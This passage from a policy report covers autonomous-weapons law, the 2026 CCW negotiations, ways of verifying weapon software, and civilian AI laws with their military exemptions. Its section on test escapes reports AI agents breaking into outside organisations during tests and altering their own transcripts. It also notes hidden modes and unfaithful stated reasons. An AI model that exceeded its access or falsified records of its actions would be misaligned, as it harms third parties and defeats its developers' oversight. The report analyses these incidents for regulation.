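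Software that only advises may get no review. Article 36 covers weapons and any "means or method of warfare", and a program that summarises reports for an officer is not obviously either. A state could argue that a tool which multiplies the number of targets an army strikes has changed its method of warfare, but it doesn't have to. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, thinks a definition that states agreed in September could widen the duty, because it covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Read literally, this might mean that a sensor or an analysis program needs a review only because it can feed information to an autonomous weapon. Sari doubts that states settled whether they meant this.

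### The Red Cross proposal and three weapons

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, proposed new rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" and those that target people. The rules would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which armies may use them. They would also require that a person be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off.

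The prohibition concerns a weapon's effects, so it can allow a system that nobody can fully explain if engineers have measured and confined its behaviour. A strict rule about inner workings would ban every neural network.

The Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles, follows rules simple enough to understand. It measures the speed and path of incoming objects by radar and fires at those that fit a simple pattern. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that operators of such weapons are usually close by and more likely to understand what might set them off. Accidents still happen. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target, though both crew members survived. The navy did not need new science to explain the accident, because the gun fires at moving objects in the sky and the aircraft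 was one.

A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever its image-recognition network labels a tank is harder to judge. Nobody can trace how the network arrives at a label, but testers can measure how often it labels a bus or a tractor "tank" in similar terrain and weather, and a boundary limits where the drone can do harm. The effects seem predictable enough over a desert battlefield without civilians, but not over a town, where the range of objects is much wider and a mistake may kill a family. The ICRC's wording covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed, so it could permit the drone over the battlefield and prohibit it over the town.

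The word "explained" is hard to interpret here. If the drone hits a tractor, an engineer may be able to say only that the network classified the tractor as a tank. Someone who interprets the word strictly would not count that as an explanation and would ban the drone everywhere.

A drone directed by a language model would fail the proposal's test if the model could choose its own targets. An order such as "stop the enemy vehicles in the valley" leaves the model to interpret "enemy", pick a route and decide what counts as stopping them. Testers cannot list all the plans the model might produce, and its written reasons may have played no part in its choice. Engineers could bring the drone much closer to passing by letting the model plan only the search and leaving the attack to a narrow recognition network that operates within fixed limits of place and time. If a person selects each target,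 the drone is not autonomous and the proposal does not apply to it, even if the model showed that person the wrong building.

The proposal would require the right kind of evidence, but "sufficiently" is as open to interpretation as the "sufficient confidence" that Directive 3000.09 requires of tests. States would need to agree on test conditions and a tolerable error rate for each type of weapon before they could use the rule to settle a disputed case.

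### The text that states agreed in September 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. The Congressional Research Service (2025) dates the first meetings to 2014 and the formal expert group to 2017. On 4 September 2026, the group agreed on a non-binding set of "elements" for a possible future instrument.

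Its definition covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of killing people by doing so, without intervention by a human operator. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that what matters is capability, regardless of the designer's purpose. A missile-defence gun that could also kill people would therefore probably count, even on a ship that used it only against missiles.

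The chair also recorded that the definition covers a weapon if the people planning the attack name only a class of targets and the system chooses among its members, but not if they have picked out a particular group, such as one formation. Directive 3000.09 distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in a similar way. The definition therefore excludes software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, however briefly the officer looks at them. If a person approved the strike on the school at Minab, as Pentagon policy requires, a treaty with this definition would not have covered it.

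The text is weaker on predictability than the ICRC's proposal. In January, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained that the draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and one delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems. By September the draft again included the terms, as qualities that states should ensure their weapons have, and delegates argued over how far to qualify them. Peru wanted the effects of these systems to be traceable and explainable. Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front of the terms. Britain objected that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning, and asked that a system's behaviour be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use.

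The chair's revised draft of 3 September softened the clause on understanding as well. He told delegates that an understanding is hard to ensure, so the new wording would "ensure that it can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. This is a realistic demand if it means that commanders can learn when a system is likely to fail, but it would be meaningless if an army could meet it by issuing a manual that goes unread.

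Delegates also disagreed about tests. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted realistic simulations, which Ukraine said must reproduce the circumstances of use. Britain thought simulations were unnecessary if a state could establish a weapon's performance in other ways. Neither side proposed a maximum failure rate. Realistic tests are worth insisting on, but without such a limit a state could get poor results and field the weapon anyway. Under the ICRC's rule, the weapon would be illegal if the results were bad enough.

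### The November conference

By then most parties wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Forty-two states had backed the chair's draft as a basis for negotiations in September 2025, and the number passed 70 in March, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the September text understated the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiations. In October a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

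The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. A plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which hardly anyone could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on screen was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three.

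The conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news site Jurist, states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol only after it is drafted. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate. Thöni has a point, since "an instrument" is more definite than the "elements" of the previous mandate. But Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028, and armies will have had two more years to field weapons that the text might restrict.

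### Why governments disagree

The governments that want a treaty argue that the existing rules were written for human decisions and that machines raise new questions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them in November and wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

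The United States prefers voluntary norms and national controls. Russia argues that the law of war already governs these weapons and that any text must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that Israel also considers existing law sufficient. Turkey opposes any binding instrument and accepted the September text only as a technical reference. It told the meeting that "human judgment" and "control" must not imply constant human direction of a weapon.

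In a 2022 working paper, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their use, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their abilities while operating. It would allow other autonomous weapons under suitable rules. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, hardly any would qualify. A drone with a stop button would fall outside the ban, and so would one that ran a language model with fixed weights, because it would not learn in use. China can therefore support a ban that would barely restrict its own programmes.

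The case for relying on existing law is stronger than campaigners usually acknowledge. The duty to spare civilians applies to any weapon, including those that nobody has invented yet, while a treaty needs a definition, and designers can build weapons that fall just outside it. A government that ignores the present rules might also ignore new ones. But existing law lacks a common standard of evidence. Each state decides in secret what counts as a feasible precaution, how to run a review and how much testing is enough. A new treaty would add little if it only restated an attacker's duties, but it would fill this gap if it required realistic tests, a stated error rate and a new review after material updates. Pressure at the Geneva talks instead favoured draft wording that would mostly have "clarified" or "codified" what the law already contains.

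### Routes outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each December from 2023 to 2025.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

These resolutions are not legally binding. In them, the General Assembly asked for reports, set up consultations in New York and urged the CCW to finish its work. Support for a treaty is smaller than the large majorities suggest, because a state can vote for more talks without wanting a ban. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

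The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, covers more kinds of system than the CCW text, including software that only advises. Its signatories say they will test military AI for well-defined uses, review its legality and train users to resist automation bias. The declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by November 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. It is unclear how far the Trump administration is still guided by it, though the US delegation at Geneva favoured similar voluntary norms.

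The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support from the largest powers. The United States and China both backed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 states endorsed the summit's document, but China declined. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

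Willing states could also write a treaty without the rest. States did this for landmines in 1997, after the CCW's parties had agreed only partial limits. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that states can also use the CCW's own procedure for formal proposals. A majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol, but opponents could use the consensus rule to block it again there. The General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt a treaty by vote. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in 2013, the Assembly adopted it within days.

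A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left it because they fear a Russian attack. Yet the treaty made anti-personnel mines harder to justify, and the United States used hardly any for decades without being a party. Autonomous drones may be harder to stigmatise, since armies expect much more from them than they did from mines. A treaty outside the CCW could still give arms makers and the ministries of member states a common test standard, which the CCW might not produce by 2028.

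### Checking what the software does

An inspector can count missiles or measure a gun barrel, but may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a person to pick its target. An engineer could also add or remove that requirement by loading a file.

Inspectors could ask to read the code, but they would learn little from a model's weights, and governments guard both. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. A state might accept a check that kept the software secret. It could register the software's hash, a short number that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters even one weight. An inspector would then compute the hash of the software on some drones and compare it with the registered one. If 1 per cent of a large fleet carried different software, checking 300 drones at random would find at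 least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. But the hash would not reveal what the registered software does, and the army could load another version after the inspector left.

Inspectors could learn more about a system's behaviour by giving the registered version a set of orders on a test range, with dummy munitions, and checking whether it ever attacked without approval. Such trials could still miss a hidden mode that a secret command switches on.

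Records of actual attacks are probably more useful. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed in 2013 that weapons keep sealed records of the human decision behind each attack. The army would deposit only a hash of each record at the time. If later accused of an autonomous strike, it would open the record, and the hash would show whether anyone had changed it. A state could still forge an approval at the moment of the strike or refuse to open the record. Even an honest record would prove only that somebody pressed a button, though its time stamps could show whether the officer had looked at the target for two seconds or ten minutes.

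## Laws for civilian AI and their military exemptions

Most companies that supply language models to armies also sell them to the public, and several governments have laws for civilian models. The main laws are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. None requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

### What each law requires

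The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Nemko Digital. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations.

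A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Euronews (2026) reported that most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta did not. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory writes a report for the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, explaining why the risks are acceptable. This is the closest any of the four laws comes to a safety case. But the company decides which risks are acceptable, and can release the model before the AI Office has formed a view.

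Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond by shutting down one model and using another.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework, and a report on each new model. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

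New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a much stronger bill. It would have required outside audits and barred companies from releasing models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite removed the audits and the ban. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

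Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The public gets a redacted copy of the report.

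The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, but does not have to judge whether a model is safe. If a company's framework promises 3,000 trials of each model, the company breaks the law by running only 2,000, while a company that promises 300 complies by running 300. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise little, though outsiders can at least see what a published framework promises.

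From January 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to have a current disclosure statement to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. Although this resembles a licence requirement, the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

| Law | Published plan | Incident report | Outside audit | Demonstration of safety | Who may stop a release |
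|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not required | Yes, "without undue delay" | No, but the Commission can evaluate models | Signatories of the code justify the risks | Nobody in advance; the Commission can seek a recall |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes, within 15 days | No | No | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours | No | No | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes, from 2028 | No | Nobody |

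The fines differ even more than the duties. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### Agents that left their test environments

The first big dispute over the EU's new powers concerns models in testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

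Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police tests, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking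 from a laboratory.

It is unclear from the Act's text whether the exemption covers these escapes. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and the escapes were unplanned.

Whether the exemption for work before release applies also depends on which model escaped. The Next Web reported that one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption would not cover it. However, Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that OpenAI's own report gives the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model used only inside the company, and argues that the Act may cover such models too. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident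 but that companies may not have to report future ones.

The Commission told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk applies from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. This reading makes sense as policy, because a company's newest and least understood model is usually the one it is still testing. Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of the exemption, and the EU's courts may have to choose between the two.

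Companies may not report incidents even when the law clearly requires it. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a public code library.

The American state laws would not clearly have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in either. In Illinois, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception can also count if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' changes to their own transcripts might qualify, but a company could reasonably dispute that.

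### How the laws leave out military use

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover systems sold for both military and civilian purposes. The exclusion follows from the EU's treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

Latham & Watkins reports that the three state laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". California's lawmakers added this exemption by amendment, according to a State Assembly analysis. A state that tried to regulate how the US military chooses targets would probably lose in court anyway, because states have little power over federal operations.

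Removing the exemption would still leave most targeting outside these laws. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
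- evade the control of its developer or user.

The public evidence does not show that a language model proposed the school at Minab as a target. If one had, the strike would have passed the law's threshold, since it killed far more than 50 people. The federal exemption might not apply, because it covers only lawful activity and a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. But if an officer approved the target, the model acted with human oversight, unless a court decided that the approval was too hasty to be "meaningful". An orchestrator that killed ten civilians by mistake every month would never reach the threshold, because the law does not add incidents together.

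The laws' computing thresholds also exclude small models. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text. A model with 10 billion weights, about the size of those Scout AI put on its vehicles, would need 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 calculations to train on 20 trillion tokens. That is about an eightieth of the 10^26 calculations at which Illinois's law starts to apply, and about an eighth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

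Developers often make small models by training them on the output of larger ones, a method called distillation. According to Willkie (2025), New York's 2025 bill would have covered some of these models if they cost more than $5 million to make. Illinois's definition has no such clause.

### One model sold to the public and to an army

An American company could train a model above all these thresholds, sell it as a chatbot in Europe and the United States, and give the US Army a copy for the five-drone orchestrator.

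The company's general duties still apply, because the model is on the civilian market. The EU requires it to keep documentation and evaluate the model, and the states require it to publish its framework and a report on the model. The army's engineers may learn from what the company publishes whether the model helps people make biological weapons, but probably not how often it confuses "ford" with "fort". In 2028 an Illinois auditor will check, among other things, whether the company follows its plan for protecting unreleased weights from tampering. That benefits the army a little, but the auditor has no reason to examine the orchestrator.

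If the company tunes a version for the army and supplies it only for military use, the AI Act doesn't apply to that version. Illinois's law seems to require the company to publish a report on any substantially modified frontier model it gives to a third party, covering, among other things, the model's intended uses. But the company may redact the report to protect national security, so the public might learn only that the version exists.

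The duty to report incidents barely applies when the military uses the model. If a fault in the chatbot seriously injures a European user, the company may have to tell the AI Office. None of the four laws is likely to require a report if the same fault sends an armed drone to the wrong building. The company might not find out about the incident, since it cannot see the army's network, and Illinois's 72-hour reporting period starts only when the company knows enough to believe an incident has occurred.

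Warnings from civilian users may also not reach the army. Incident reports in Illinois are confidential, and state officials can share them with the federal government but do not have to. If the Commission had the chatbot withdrawn in Europe, the army's copy would keep running.

An army could close much of this gap by requiring the company, in its contract, to hand over its EU documentation, the full audit reports and every incident report that concerns the shared weights. Most of these documents will exist anyway, so the extra cost would be small. But they wouldn't show that the orchestrator works, and only the military's own rules or a law passed by Congress could require the US Army to show that.

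### Licences that depend on a safety case

A stronger law could require a licence. A developer would submit a safety case for a stated use and could not put the system into service until a regulator accepted the case. The regulator would review the case again after any substantial change, such as a new version of the model. New York's abandoned ban was weaker because it left the company to judge the risk before release.

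One objection is that reviews would be slow and burdensome. If a review took four months and a developer released a new model every three, the approved version would always be out of date. Regulators could reduce the burden by licensing dangerous uses instead of models. A homework helper might not need a licence, but a companion chatbot for children or an agent that controls a hospital's computers would. But many firms that build such products are small, and each would have to write its own safety case.

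Companies also worry about secrecy, since a regulator would need to see test results and perhaps model weights. Illinois's audit rules partly address this by letting auditors read unredacted material under security protocols, for example only on the company's premises. An army could similarly use reviewers with security clearances.

The argument about rivals is stronger for military AI than for civilian AI. The EU cannot require the Russian army to get a licence, but it can require one from every company that sells in the EU, including foreign ones, so European companies would not lose customers at home to unlicensed competitors.

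The hardest objection is that nobody yet has a reliable way to judge such a case. Tests and internal checks cannot show that a large model has no hidden harmful behaviour. A strict regulator would have to refuse every use that depends on ruling out such behaviour, and a lenient one would issue licences that give little assurance of safety. People who think developers should carry the burden of proof will accept the refusals, but people who think delay causes more deaths than it prevents will not. The objection applies much less to a camera drone that ordinary code keeps inside a safe area.

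### Limits on capability

Governments or companies could also limit how capable models become. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time.

They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A lower number means better prediction, so each limit would be a minimum perplexity.

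Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published its own figures four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results and can make it better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

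A numerical limit is easier to check than a safety case, and a shared one would reduce some of the worry about rivals if the rivals joined. But a limit on the most capable models is a poor way to regulate weapons, because the small models that fit on drones predict text less well than large ones and would stay within the limit even if they often chose the wrong target.
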